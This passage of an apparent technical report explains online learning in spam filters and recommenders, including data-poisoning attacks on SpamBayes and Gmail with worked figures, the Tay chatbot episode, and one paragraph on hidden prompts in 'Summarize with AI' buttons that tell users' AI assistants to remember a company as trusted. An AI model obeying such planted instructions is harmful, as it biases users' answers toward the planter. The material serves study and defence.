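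Some later filters handled misspellings better even before an update. Sculley and Wachman (2007), in *Relaxed Online SVMs in the TREC Spam Filtering Track*, used overlapping strings of four characters instead of words. "Mortgage" contains five such strings and "m0rtgage" shares three of them, so part of what the filter has learned about "mortgage" still applies.

Spammers can also vary the sender, the layout and the message itself. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen (2007) describe Gmail's defences in *The War Against Spam*. They say that during a concentrated campaign, such as a fraud aimed at one bank's customers, the source and content can change hourly, and they conclude that learning must be online and must adapt to a small number of examples. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complains that machine learning had become the cat-and-mouse game that the builders of the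 first statistical filters thought they had avoided.

The 2007 TREC tests provide the best measurement of how much worse spam filters perform when frozen. *TREC 2007 Public Corpus* (Cormack and Lynam, 2007) describes a collection of all 75,419 messages delivered to one server between 8 April and 6 July. In one test the filters received the correct labels for the whole period, and in another for only the first 10,000 messages. If mail arrived at a steady rate, the filters in the second test learned for about twelve days and then ran frozen for eleven weeks.

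One version of Sculley and Wachman's filter had a ranking error of 0.0099% with continuous answers and 0.0214% when frozen. The error of SpamProbe, an open-source filter that they ran for comparison, rose from 0.0617% to 0.1373%. On a private collection, the error of Sculley and Wachman's best version rose from 0.0042% to 0.0568%, more than thirteenfold. They attribute the loss to concept drift, but the test does not separate drift from the effect of seeing fewer examples. A filter that gets answers for 75,000 messages would probably be more accurate than one that stops at 10,000 even if spam never changed.

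Even when frozen, these filters remained accurate by everyday standards. Cormack also found that the newer mail in the 2006 tests was no harder to filter than the previous year's, although the volume of one person's spam had tripled. In *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2007) concluded that spammers had not defeated filters that read the content of messages. Since all of these filters were learning as they went, this is evidence that learning filters kept pace with spammers.

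Accuracy depended more on whose corrections the filter received than on whether the corrections stopped. In another 2007 test, the filters received correct answers for only one recipient's mail, 30,388 messages in all. Sculley and Wachman's filter had a ranking error of 0.0167% on that person's mail and 1.82% on everyone else's. Its overall error was about four times that of the frozen version, which had received a third as many answers, but for all recipients' mail. In the same test, NIST found that Cormack's 100-line filter misclassified 0.55% of wanted mail and 1.76% of spam. A shared filter that learns mainly from a few active users can therefore come to classify their mail well and other people's poorly, even if none of those users means harm.

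### Poisoning the training mail

Data poisoning means feeding a learner chosen examples so that it learns what the attacker wants. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how to do this to SpamBayes. They assumed that an attacker can send mail that the victim's filter will train on, can write the body of each message but not its headers, and cannot stop the filter from labelling the messages as spam.

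Nelson and colleagues described a dictionary attack, which makes wanted mail look like spam. The attacker sends messages containing a huge number of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, so it raises the spam score of every word in them. Wanted mail then starts landing in the spam folder, until the user stops using the filter and sees all the spam again.

Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 wanted messages. "Meeting" occurs in 500 wanted messages and 50 spam ones, so its raw spam score is 0.09. "Quorum" occurs in 5 wanted messages and no spam, so its raw score is 0. The attacker now sends 101 messages that contain both words. The score of "meeting" rises to only 0.23, but the score of "quorum" rises to 0.95. The attack does the most damage through uncommon words, which used to identify the user's mail as wanted.

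Nelson and colleagues tried this on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Using a list of 90,000 words taken from online discussion groups, 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of wanted mail. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack, since each attack message contained tens of thousands of words. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would have made the attack much harder. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance in word count, and point out that an attack with fewer words would probably be harder to detect.

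They also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one particular message. A company bidding for a contract, for example, could send the customer spam full of its rival's name and products, so that the rival's bid goes to the spam folder. The researchers added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker had guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently than before the attack.

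Their main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter on 20 messages, with and without the new one, and compares how well the two versions classify 50 others. It repeats this five times with different samples and discards the new message if including it makes classification too much worse. Each dictionary-attack message reduced the number of correctly classified wanted messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam.

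That was a small trial, with 120 ordinary spam messages. RONI failed against the focused attack because a message built to block next week's bid does no harm to the mail already in the test sample. Nelson and colleagues also tried resetting the filter's thresholds after an attack. No wanted mail then went to the spam folder, but the filter marked nearly all spam as "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail.

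When the paper reached the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason, who wrote SpamAssassin's word-counting component, suggested adopting RONI. Van Gasse (2008) replied that he thought he was already doing something similar by intuition whenever he trained his filter by hand.

Later researchers extended poisoning to other learning algorithms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* studies attacks on the family of methods that Sculley and Wachman used, and assumes the attacker knows all the training data. This is usually unrealistic, though an attacker might collect similar data instead.

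### Attempts to mislead Gmail

Gmail learns from its users on a much larger scale. In the system that Taylor and colleagues describe, Google counted the spam and wanted mail from each internet address and domain, using automatic verdicts and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Google used these counts to give each sender a reputation, which could change very quickly. It also trained classifiers on the users' reports.

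The reports were patchy because many users never sent any. If the system assumes that unreported mail is wanted, and fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it enter the training data labelled as wanted mail. To limit the problem, Google used several rules of thumb to choose its training examples.

Spammers exploited the same weakness deliberately. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein 2018), an overview by a Google security researcher, says that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. They made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The overview does not say how much spam got through, so the episode is good evidence that attackers try to poison a major online service's filter, but weaker evidence of how much harm they do.

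The Gmail attackers tried to get spam accepted as wanted mail, the opposite of the dictionary attack's aim. Nelson and colleagues had excluded this kind of attack from their experiments, though they noted that it could be more powerful. It was easy to attempt at Gmail because anyone with an account could mark spam as "not spam".

Bursztein recommends three defences: limiting how many training examples can come from one user or a small group, comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and requiring each new version to classify a fixed set of known attacks and normal mail correctly before it goes live. Unlike RONI, the last two test a whole version of the model, so they can catch damage from many messages that each look harmless. Gmail also combined a linear classifier with a neural network and sender reputations, so that skewing one of them would not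 be enough to defeat the filter.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how often the largest mail providers update their filters in 2025 and 2026, and providers keep some details secret to hinder spammers. Taylor and colleagues warned against showing users how strongly the filter suspected each message, because spammers test their mail on their own accounts. Bursztein advises giving attackers as little feedback as possible and mentions "a few other secret techniques" in Gmail. The two descriptions suggest that sender reputations change continuously, while engineers train, compare and launch the classifiers as separate versions. Zinkevich's advice to update learned spam models at least daily is consistent with this, but it does not show how often any provider updates its models now.

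### Fake ratings and the Tay chatbot

The same attack works on any system that learns from public reactions. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on the CNN app to push it down in app stores. Bursztein also describes attackers who add fake likes to innocent people's posts, hoping the platform will punish the owners. Similarly, fake clicks on an ad would enter a click model's training data.

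The best-known supposed case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter and other services in March 2016 and withdrew within a day, after it posted racist and sexist messages. Tay clearly shows what can happen when a company releases a poorly filtered chatbot to the public, but it is not established that its weights changed during that day. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability, and *IBTimes UK* quotes Tay's website as promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so many people concluded that users had taught it to be racist. Microsoft did not explain how the attack worked, as PCWorld noted at the time. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) traced many of the worst posts to a "repeat after me" command, which made Tay copy whatever a user typed. The blog first claimed that Tay had also learned the planted phrases, but withdrew this the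 same day after finding no sign that Tay reused them. Smerity, in *TayAndYou*, found that many offensive replies nearly duplicated older tweets, so they probably came from the original training data, and thought it entirely possible that Tay did no online learning at all. Neither writer had access to Tay's code.

### Poisoning without online updates

Poisoning does not require online learning. Nelson and colleagues assumed that the victim retrained SpamBayes periodically, for instance once a week, and their attack needed only a way to get messages into the training data. A filter that counts words and trains on every message ends up with the same totals whether it updates them after each message or recounts the whole collection once a week.

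The schedule does affect when the damage starts. In the invented example, an online filter would give "quorum" a neutral raw score of 0.5 after five attack messages. A filter that retrains weekly would be unaffected until the next version, which would take in all 101 attack messages at once. The delay helps only if the operator uses it to look for suspicious messages or to test the new version. Without such checks, automatic retraining produces the same poisoned filter a few days later.

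How an operator repairs a poisoned filter also depends on the kind of model. With a word-counting filter, the operator can remove a bad message's effect exactly by subtracting its words from the counts. In a filter trained by gradient steps, each update depends on the weights produced by earlier updates, so the operator has to restore a version saved before the poisoned mail arrived and retrain it without that mail.

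Freezing a filter would protect it from poisoning, but according to Nelson and colleagues, most attacks on spam filters did not touch the training data. The attackers reworded their messages until the filter accepted them. A frozen filter would still be vulnerable to this, and spammers could take as long as they liked to find wording that works. Every copy of the message would then get through until someone installed a new version of the filter.

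Attackers can also plant lasting changes in systems whose weights stay fixed. Microsoft's researchers identified more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When a user clicks the button, the hidden prompt instructs the user's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source, so that the assistant will favour it in later answers. The planted text is stored in the assistant's memory, which a ban on weight updates would not cover.

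## Recommenders that learn by trial and error

The correct label for a message shows whether either of a spam filter's possible verdicts would have been right. A recommender gets less information. If a news site puts one article at the top of its page, the site can record whether the reader clicks, but not how the reader would have responded to another article. As with click models, the system's choices therefore determine what data it can learn from.

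### The contextual bandit loop

Researchers call this problem a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines finds out what one pays only by playing it. "Contextual" means that the system has some information about the situation before it chooses. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, describe a system at Microsoft that repeats these steps:

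1. Observe the context x, such as the reader's location and the topics of stories they have clicked on.
2. Choose an item a with a rule called a policy, which gives each available item some probability.
3. Record x, a and p, the probability that the policy gave to the item it chose.
4. Wait for the reward r, for instance 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and add it to the record.
5. Update the policy with the completed record.

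### Why a learner has to explore

Suppose two articles each have a true click-through rate of 10%, and a site shows each of them ten times. About 14% of the time, one article will get two clicks and the other none by chance.

A learner that always picks the article with the higher observed rate now shows only the first one. Its estimate for that article falls from 20% towards the true 10% but never reaches zero, so the learner never shows the second article again. Its estimate for the second stays at 0% however much data the site collects, because all the new data is about the first.

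The site loses no clicks here because the articles are equally good, though the second article's author loses an audience. But an article with a true click rate of 15% would also get no clicks in its first ten showings about 20% of the time. If the site dropped it for an article with a rate of 10%, it would lose a third of its possible clicks.

The remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an item that does not look best, to learn more about it. The simplest method, epsilon-greedy, picks an item at random in a fixed share of cases. If that share is 10%, the second article would get about 50 of the next 1,000 showings and about five clicks. Its estimated click rate would rise to 8.3%, close to the first article's 10.1%. But epsilon-greedy explores hopeless items as often as promising ones.

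### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore more selectively. They add a bonus to each item's estimate, and the bonus shrinks as the item is shown more times. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, tested a simple version with a bonus of α/√n, where n is the number of times the item has been shown and α is a constant that engineers choose.

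With α at 1, both articles in the example start with a bonus of 0.316, so the first scores 0.516 and the second 0.316. The site shows the first article 20 more times and gets two more clicks. Its estimate is now 4/30 and its bonus 0.183, for a score of 0.3159. The second article's score is still 0.3162, so the site shows it next.

LinUCB, the algorithm that Li and colleagues proposed, does the same for each kind of reader. It scores an article as:

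score = θ·x + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

Here x is a list of numbers describing the reader and θ is the article's list of weights, so θ·x is the estimated click rate. The second term is the bonus. The matrix A records which kinds of reader have seen the article. It starts as the identity matrix, and the running total b starts at zero. Each showing adds xxᵀ to A and r times x to b, and the weights are θ = A⁻¹b.

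Suppose that x is (1, 0) for sports fans and (0, 1) for everyone else. The site has shown an article to 99 sports fans, 15 of whom clicked, and to three other readers, none of whom did. The diagonal entries of A are 100 and 4, so the estimates are 0.15 for sports fans and 0 for the others. With α at 0.5, the bonuses are 0.05 and 0.25. The article scores 0.20 for a sports fan and 0.25 for another reader, so the site may still show it to the group that has hardly seen it.

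### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which Microsoft's ad team considered for trying out ads it was unsure about, keeps a probability distribution over each item's possible click rates. It draws one rate at random from each distribution and shows the item with the highest draw.

For clicks, the usual choice is a Beta distribution, which needs only two numbers. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, each click adds one to the first number and each non-click adds one to the second. The two articles in the example have reached Beta(3, 9) and Beta(1, 11). The second article's draw is higher 10.7% of the time, so it gets about that share of the next showings. If the first article reaches four clicks in 30 showings before the second is shown again, the second's chance of having the higher draw rises to 20%.

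The starting distribution matters a lot for new items. In *Dynamic Prior Thompson Sampling for Cold-Start Exploration in Recommender Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the trouble it caused at Roblox, a gaming platform that uses the method to choose the thumbnail that advertises each game. If the best existing thumbnail has a success rate of 3%, a new one that starts from Beta(1, 1) beats it in about 97% of draws. Production systems often update only every two to eight hours, so a bad thumbnail can fill the page for that long.

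The solution sets the starting distribution so that a new item beats the current best with a chosen probability. In a 20-day live test with target probabilities of 3% and 10%, this method cut wasted showings by up to 21% and raised the rate at which people went on to play by up to 0.20%.

### The Yahoo! experiment

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on data from the most prominent panel of Yahoo!'s front page, which highlighted one article from a pool that editors refreshed hourly. In May 2009, Yahoo! showed a randomly chosen article on a random share of visits and recorded whether the visitor clicked. The researchers tuned LinUCB and the other algorithms on 4.7 million of these visits and compared them on about 36 million more from a single week. For LinUCB, they represented each visitor as six numbers, five measuring how closely the visitor matched typical groups of readers and one constant.

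The researchers tested LinUCB on a replay of the log rather than on live visitors. For each event, the algorithm picked an article. If its pick matched the one Yahoo! had shown, the algorithm received the result and updated its weights. Otherwise, the test skipped the event.

Because Yahoo! had chosen among the K available articles at random, each algorithm's choice matched Yahoo!'s in about one event in K, and the matching events were a fair sample. The proof assumes that visits are independent, so a replay cannot show how earlier recommendations change what the same person does later.

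LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an epsilon-greedy learner that ignored who the reader was. It also got 11% more than a policy that always showed the article with the best overall click rate, chosen in hindsight, so its advantage must have come from matching articles to readers. When the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shared some weights between articles beat the same epsilon-greedy learner by 20%.

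Li and colleagues also measured how much exploring reduced clicks. They compared the click rate while each algorithm was exploring with the rate when the site simply showed the article that looked best. Exploring lowered the click rate by 17% under epsilon-greedy, but by less than 2% under the simple UCB method.

### Testing a new policy on old choices

Replay works when the original choices were uniformly random. Step 3 of the loop records p so that operators can use logs with unequal probabilities too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site showed article A with a probability of 90% and article B with a probability of 10% to 1,000 readers, half of them on phones:

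| Readers | Article | Showings | Clicks | Clicks ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | A | 450 | 45 | 50 |
| Phone | B | 50 | 8 | 80 |
| Computer | A | 450 | 45 | 50 |
| Computer | B | 50 | 4 | 40 |

Dividing by the probability, a method called inverse propensity scoring, makes up for how rarely the site showed B. Always showing A would have produced about 100 clicks, and always showing B about 120. Showing B on phones and A on computers would have produced 80 + 50 = 130 clicks, a 13% click rate, though the site never ran that policy.

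The estimate for B on phones is rough because it depends on only eight clicks. If the site had never shown B, there would be no data to estimate from. But one log can be used to evaluate any number of policies. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the data needed for 21 ordinary live comparisons would be enough to evaluate a billion policies.

The recorded probabilities have to be correct, and errors are easy to make. At MSN, Microsoft's news site, editors sometimes pinned an article in place, and a badly designed log could record the editors' choice with the algorithm's probability. When Agarwal and colleagues simulated this error in 10% of the training records, the policy's estimated performance in training differed from its performance in testing by a factor of three.

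An accurate estimate can still mislead if the reward is wrong. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a bandit that chose among five push messages. Before launch, a check on logged data showed that one candidate reward would have steered the bandit away from the company's main goal. The replacement sends a random message 10% of the time, which keeps supplying data for such checks.

### Microsoft's Decision Service

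Agarwal and colleagues describe the Decision Service, which became the default on MSN's homepage for logged-in users in early 2016. Editors selected and ranked a few dozen articles, and the service's policy chose which to show each reader. It picked at random from the editors' selection 33% of the time. The service waited ten minutes for clicks before learning from each showing, because otherwise "clickbait" that attracts fast clicks would gain an unfair advantage. It sent a new model to the serving machines every five minutes.

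In a two-week live test, the service raised clicks on one panel by more than 25% over the editors' ranking. On another panel, with ten times the traffic, the gain was 5.3%. Measures of longer-term use, such as the number of visits per user, held steady or improved.

In MSN's data, a news policy also goes out of date quickly. A policy trained on one day and then frozen achieved 73% of the click rate of a policy trained on the second day's data, and only 46% by the third day. This loss is far larger than the roughly 1% Facebook found when it retrained its ad model weekly instead of daily, partly because the articles change. If a rule froze the policy, MSN could fall back on its editors' ranking, but it would lose the gains above.

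### YouTube's policy-gradient recommender

A bandit treats each choice as separate. Reinforcement learning, the broader family of trial-and-error methods, can also credit a choice for later outcomes. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube model that nominated videos from a catalogue of millions for a separate model to rank. The first model's reward for a recommendation added up the viewer's activity over the following four to ten hours.

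The model gave each video a probability π. The training algorithm, REINFORCE, changed the weights to make a recommended video more likely in proportion to the reward R that followed:

change in weights ∝ R × (π/β) × gradient of log π

The ratio π/β corrects for the fact that YouTube's logs recorded the choices of earlier versions of the recommender and of other recommenders, which had chosen the video with probability β. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items with rewards from 1 to 10 and a log in which the worst items appeared most often. Without the correction, the learner gave the highest probabilities to items 5 and 6 and only 4.5% to the best item. With the correction, it settled on the best item.

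A second correction accounted for showing several videos at once. If the system draws 16 times and a video has a 20% chance in each draw, the video has a 97% chance of appearing on the page, so raising that 20% further does little. The correction shrinks the updates for such videos, which leaves room for other videos.

Chen and colleagues ruled out epsilon-greedy exploration because choosing at random from all of YouTube would probably produce inappropriate recommendations. Their system always included the most probable videos and drew the rest at random from the next most probable. To measure the benefit of exploring, they served this random version to 5% of users and trained a model partly on the results. Users of that model spent 0.07% more time watching than users of a model trained without this data.

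The first correction nearly tripled the share of nominations that went to videos outside the top ranks but did not significantly change viewing time. The second raised viewing time by 0.85%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these gains cannot be added together, because each improvement became the baseline for the next test.

YouTube's reinforcement learning model learned from logs up to a day old, rather than adjusting itself from moment to moment as it acted. Its operators trained it continuously and released new versions, much as the operators of a click model do.

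### What runs in 2025 and 2026

Large companies now use bandits for many small choices. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that picks thumbnails for billions of short videos. The system extracts a few frames from each video, screens them for quality and safety, and uses Thompson sampling to choose among them.

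The researchers tested the system on about 5% of users before launching it for everyone. The click rate, counting only clicks that led to satisfied viewing, rose by 1.72% compared with a fixed frame from the middle of the video. Choosing frames at random lowered it by 0.86%. The researchers rejected UCB because results arrive late, and UCB would show every visitor the same frame until they arrived.

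The Google system learns by counting how often each frame is shown and how often it succeeds, and it recalculates the distributions for each request. Whether these counts are weights depends on how "weights" is defined, as it does for the word counts in a spam filter.

Pinterest uses several of these methods together. In *PinEqualizer*, Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that since 2024 the company has used Thompson sampling to choose which new images to try out, and UCB bonuses when ranking them. Pinterest's most advanced ranking model applies the LinUCB formula to the last layer of a neural network. An image leaves the exploration pool once it has performed well enough, or once even an optimistic estimate of its appeal is too low. These methods, along with other changes to reduce the advantage of older content, helped increase showings of new content by 350%. The number of successful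 content providers nearly doubled in a year.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, explain why ordinary tests undervalue such systems. The two groups of users in a test share one catalogue, so videos discovered through exploration in one group also benefit the other. They therefore split the videos as well as the users on a large short-video platform, and set aside slots for new and little-seen videos in one half. Over three months, about 50% more videos in that half passed each popularity threshold from 10,000 to 10 million positive interactions.

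Other systems are still being tested or have narrower uses. Dream11, an Indian fantasy-sports company, tried a contextual bandit on 6 million users in early 2025, according to *Hierarchical Contextual Uplift Bandits for Catalog Personalization* (2026). Its reward gave revenue twice the weight of either engagement or retention. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026) reports a two-week test in which LinUCB ordered the panels on a shopping page, using 30% of the traffic. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends YouTube's π/β correction over several steps and still trains only on stored logs.

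### Experimenting on users

Exploration means showing people items to find out how they react, usually without asking them. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues argue that experiments run by autonomous systems pose risks that have received too little attention. They call the issue urgent because it concerns infrastructure that many people depend on, such as transport and healthcare. Sarah Bird, the lead author, also worked on the Decision Service. Microsoft Research's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* (2016) notes that online experiments are often designed to "provoke changes in" users' behavior, and that there has been very little public debate about them.

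The usual reply is that operators explore only among approved options and with a small share of traffic. The first part is largely true of the systems above. MSN's random picks came from its editors' selection, YouTube drew from videos that its model already rated highly, and Google screened its frames. The worst likely result for a user is a dull article or an unappealing picture. A system that chose medical treatments by trial and error could do much more harm.

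The second half of the argument, that these systems explore on only a small share of traffic, is weaker. The share is often small only during the trial. YouTube explored on 5% of users during its test but then launched the random version fully. MSN chose at random for a third of its decisions, and Google's thumbnail system now covers all users.

Defenders can also argue that a recommender that never explores still relies on guesses about what people want, and may rarely recommend good work because of ten unlucky showings. This is a good argument for exploring, but it does not show that users have agreed to it. Telling users about the exploration or letting them opt out would address the objection more directly, and the operator would lose only some of its data.

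A literal ban on weight updates would not ensure that users consent to experiments, and a rule about consent would have to cover frozen systems too. MSN could freeze its policy and still show a third of its readers a random article, and companies routinely compare two fixed versions of a product on users who do not know they are in a test. Conversely, a recommender could update its weights every minute without ever exploring.

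## Large recommenders updated within minutes, and how updates are checked and undone

When a recommender sends out new weights every minute, people have no time to look at each version before users get it, so the checks have to be part of the software that carries data from users to the trainer and weights back. Liu and colleagues at ByteDance gave an early public account of such software in 2022, describing a system called Monolith. Engineers at Yandex, Kuaishou and Meta have since described newer systems.

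### The path of one event

Suppose a viewer watches a video about camping and presses "like". In a system built like Monolith, the like reaches the model in these steps:

1. The app reports the like, and a logging program adds it to a queue that other programs read. A second queue holds the features that the model used when it chose the video, such as the viewer's recent history.
2. A program called a joiner finds the features that belong to the like and combines the two into a training example.
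3. The trainer reads the example and takes a gradient step. This changes the weights for this viewer and this video, and very slightly changes the neural network that all users share.
4. At intervals, the trainer saves a checkpoint.
5. Many operators test the new weights on recent data.
6. The trainer sends the changed weights to the serving machines, which use them for the next request.

Most of the difficulty is in joining user actions, such as likes, with the features from the same request. Actions and features can arrive in any order, so ByteDance gives each request a unique key that the joiner uses to match them. A viewer may also buy a product days after seeing it, and the joiner cannot hold every set of features in memory for that long. It keeps some in memory and the rest on disk, and searches both when an action arrives.

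Most recommendations never get a response, so the joiner needs a cutoff after which it records a "no". Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of viewers like a video but only half of them do so within 15 minutes. If the joiner closes each example after 15 minutes and ignores later likes, the model learns a rate of 5%. Waiting longer gives better labels but older training data. According to the *Sona Technical Report*, Yandex Music closes a listening session after a gap of a few minutes, but always waits at least 15 minutes in total. That suits music, where people skip a track or let it play, better than it would suit shopping.

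The joiner must also attach the features as they stood when the model made its choice. If it looked up the viewer's history after the like, the history would already contain the like, and the model would learn to predict likes from the likes themselves. Yandex's serving software therefore records when the listener's history ended for each request, and leaves out everything later when it rebuilds the model's input. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a recommender of a similar design that takes the same precaution.

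Examples without an action vastly outnumber the others, so ByteDance trains on only a sample of them. Google's click model corrects for such sampling by giving the sampled examples extra weight, while ByteDance corrects the predictions afterwards. If the trainer keeps one in ten of the examples without an action and the model predicts a 50% chance of a like, the correction lowers the odds from 1:1 to 1:10, a probability of 9.1%.

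### Sending out the new weights

ByteDance's models take up several terabytes, mostly for embedding tables, which hold a list of learned numbers for each user, video or other item. Sending a whole model would strain the network, and each serving machine would need room for the old and new copies at once. The trainer therefore tracks which entries have changed since the last transfer and sends only those. Liu and colleagues give the example of 100,000 entries changing in a minute. Each entry has 1,024 four-byte numbers, so the update is about 400 megabytes.

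ByteDance sends the shared neural network only once a day, so the serving machines mostly combine fresh entries with an older network. That combination never existed in the trainer, but Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from it.

The tables also grow and shrink automatically. A new user or video gets an entry only after it has appeared often enough, and an entry expires after a period of inactivity. Engineers set both thresholds.

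In the tests on public ad data described earlier, updating the model during use raised AUC by less than half a percentage point. In ByteDance's live test of one of its own ad models, online training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training on each of seven days. Liu and colleagues do not say how old the batch-trained model was, so it is unclear how much of that gain daily retraining would have captured.

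### What runs in 2025 and 2026

Older recommenders score items that another program has already picked out. Several of the newest instead generate codes that stand for items, one part at a time, much as a language model generates words. Sona, Yandex Music's model, uses a three-part code for each track, with 32,000 possible values for each part. It generates likely codes, looks up the matching tracks and outputs them as a ranked list.

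Yandex tried versions of Sona with between 264 million and 659 million weights, far fewer than ByteDance's tables hold. In a live test on smart speakers, Sona replaced a chain of separate models, including more than 15 for finding candidate tracks. It raised the number of active users by 4.53% and total listening time by 6.30%. The test compared two whole designs, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the ten-minute update cycle.

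The system in *Gryphon-v2* also sends out new weights every ten minutes. Each update takes tens of minutes, so several must overlap. The model that serves users has typically learned from events less than an hour old.

Kuaishou's *TAGR* picks ads for live sales broadcasts, where the product on sale can change within minutes. The system recomputes every active ad's code each minute to match what the streamer is selling. These updates change a lookup table, while separate training on users' reactions updates the model's weights. For each request, the model generates 256 codes, and other software turns them into ads, filters them and ranks them.

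*RecoGEM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that serves more than ten families of code-generating models at Kuaishou. At the busiest time, the serving machines received 107 weight updates a minute. This counts updates to each serving process separately, so it does not mean that one model changed 107 times. In the busiest hour, each server received 346 gigabytes of new weights.

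Serving machines must keep taking requests while they update, so Kuaishou prepares the new version alongside the old one and then switches over. A request in progress has to finish with a consistent set of weights and codes, because a code's meaning can change when engineers refresh the code tables. If the first part of a code meant "smartphones" in the old table and "kettles" in the new one, a request that switched tables halfway could return the wrong products.

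Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content-sharing platform also known as Rednote, updates part of its system more cautiously. *Causality Enhancement for Cross-Domain Recommendation* (Wu, Wu et al., 2025) describes a module that learns how a person's interest in written posts carries over to videos, and vice versa. Xiaohongshu trains everything in full once a day, on one day's data. Between those runs, it freezes the module's neural network and updates only its embedding tables, starting from the previous day's checkpoint. Freezing the network keeps the module's output stable for the larger recommender that uses it. The platform has used the module since April 2025. In a two-week live test, the module raised the time people spent on videos by 0.33%.

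Some models are now so large that even sending only the changes takes too long. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* cites a 96-terabyte model at Meta and one of more than 200 terabytes at Kuaishou. In a ByteDance system, over 10% of the table entries changed within ten minutes. At that rate, a 200-terabyte model would have 20 terabytes of changes to send, which would take more than 26 minutes over a 100-gigabit link.

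The proposed answer, LiveUpdate, trains on the serving machines themselves, whose processors were never more than about 20% busy. It leaves the main table W alone and learns a correction to it. The number list that the model uses for item i is:

W[i] + A[i] × B

A has a short row for each item, and B is one small table that all items share. If each list in W has 16 numbers and each row of A has three, the correction needs about a fifth as much memory as the full table. LiveUpdate cuts that to under 2% by keeping rows of A only for items that change often. The machines exchange their corrections at intervals, so two of them may briefly give different answers to the same request.

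In tests on recorded production traffic, LiveUpdate was 0.04% to 0.24% more accurate than methods that send only changed weights. Running training and serving side by side more than doubled the slowest response times, but giving each job its own group of processor cores prevented this.

A recommender can also stay current for long periods without weight updates. *Mutable Low-Rank Sketches for Retrain-Free Recommendation* (Garcia and Clayton, 2026) describes a method that keeps the model fixed and recomputes a user's representation whenever they rate something. Over 30 batches of new data, refitting the model at intervals brought no benefit on a very sparse set of music ratings. On a denser set, the fixed model's typical error ended up about 0.08 rating points above that of a regularly refitted model.

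### Checks before an update reaches users

One common fault is a feature that changes its meaning. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model predicts likes and gives a video's age in days a weight of −0.02. If the other active weights sum to −2, the model predicts an 11.5% chance of a like for a two-day-old video. Then someone changes the software that supplies the age so that it sends hours instead of days. The 2 becomes 48, and the prediction drops to 4.9%.

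A frozen model would make that mistake too, but in an online learner the next like makes it much worse. The gradient for the age weight is (0.049 − 1) × 48, or −45.6. At a learning rate of 0.01, the weight rises from −0.02 to 0.436, and the predicted chance of a like rises to almost 100%. After engineers restore the correct units, the model still predicts 24.5% for the two-day-old video, even if no other weight has moved, because the age weight is still wrong.

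Gradient clipping limits this damage by capping the size of any one step. With the correct units, the like would have produced a gradient of −1.77. If the trainer caps gradients at 2 in either direction, the faulty one moves the weight only to zero, and the prediction after the repair is 11.9%. Yandex clips Sona's gradients to limit outlier updates. Kuaishou caps the importance of any single training example and limits how strongly an unusually high or low reward can count. Because a cap limits only individual steps, thousands of small steps in the same wrong direction will still ruin the weight, so some other check has to catch a lasting fault.

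Before training, Yandex removes sessions that look like bots or fraud, which also makes data poisoning harder. It screens out very short listening histories, which would otherwise dominate the gradient. It also drops sessions in which an experimental model chose the music, so that the main model doesn't learn from listeners' reactions to any unsuitable tracks the other model played.

An operator can also test a model on the next batch of data before training on it, as in progressive validation. ByteDance did this in a simulation, splitting two days of clicks into as many as 100 slices in time order. For each slice, it copied the trainer's weights to a serving model, measured that model's AUC on the slice, and then trained on the slice. In the example above, the switch from days to hours would make the loss jump on the next slice, and software could withhold the update.

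This test does not catch a fault in the labels. If the app stops reporting likes, every example becomes a "no", and the model learns that nobody likes anything. The next slice contains no likes either, so the model's predictions look excellent. To notice the fault, the operator needs a count of likes per hour or some other measure that does not depend on the model.

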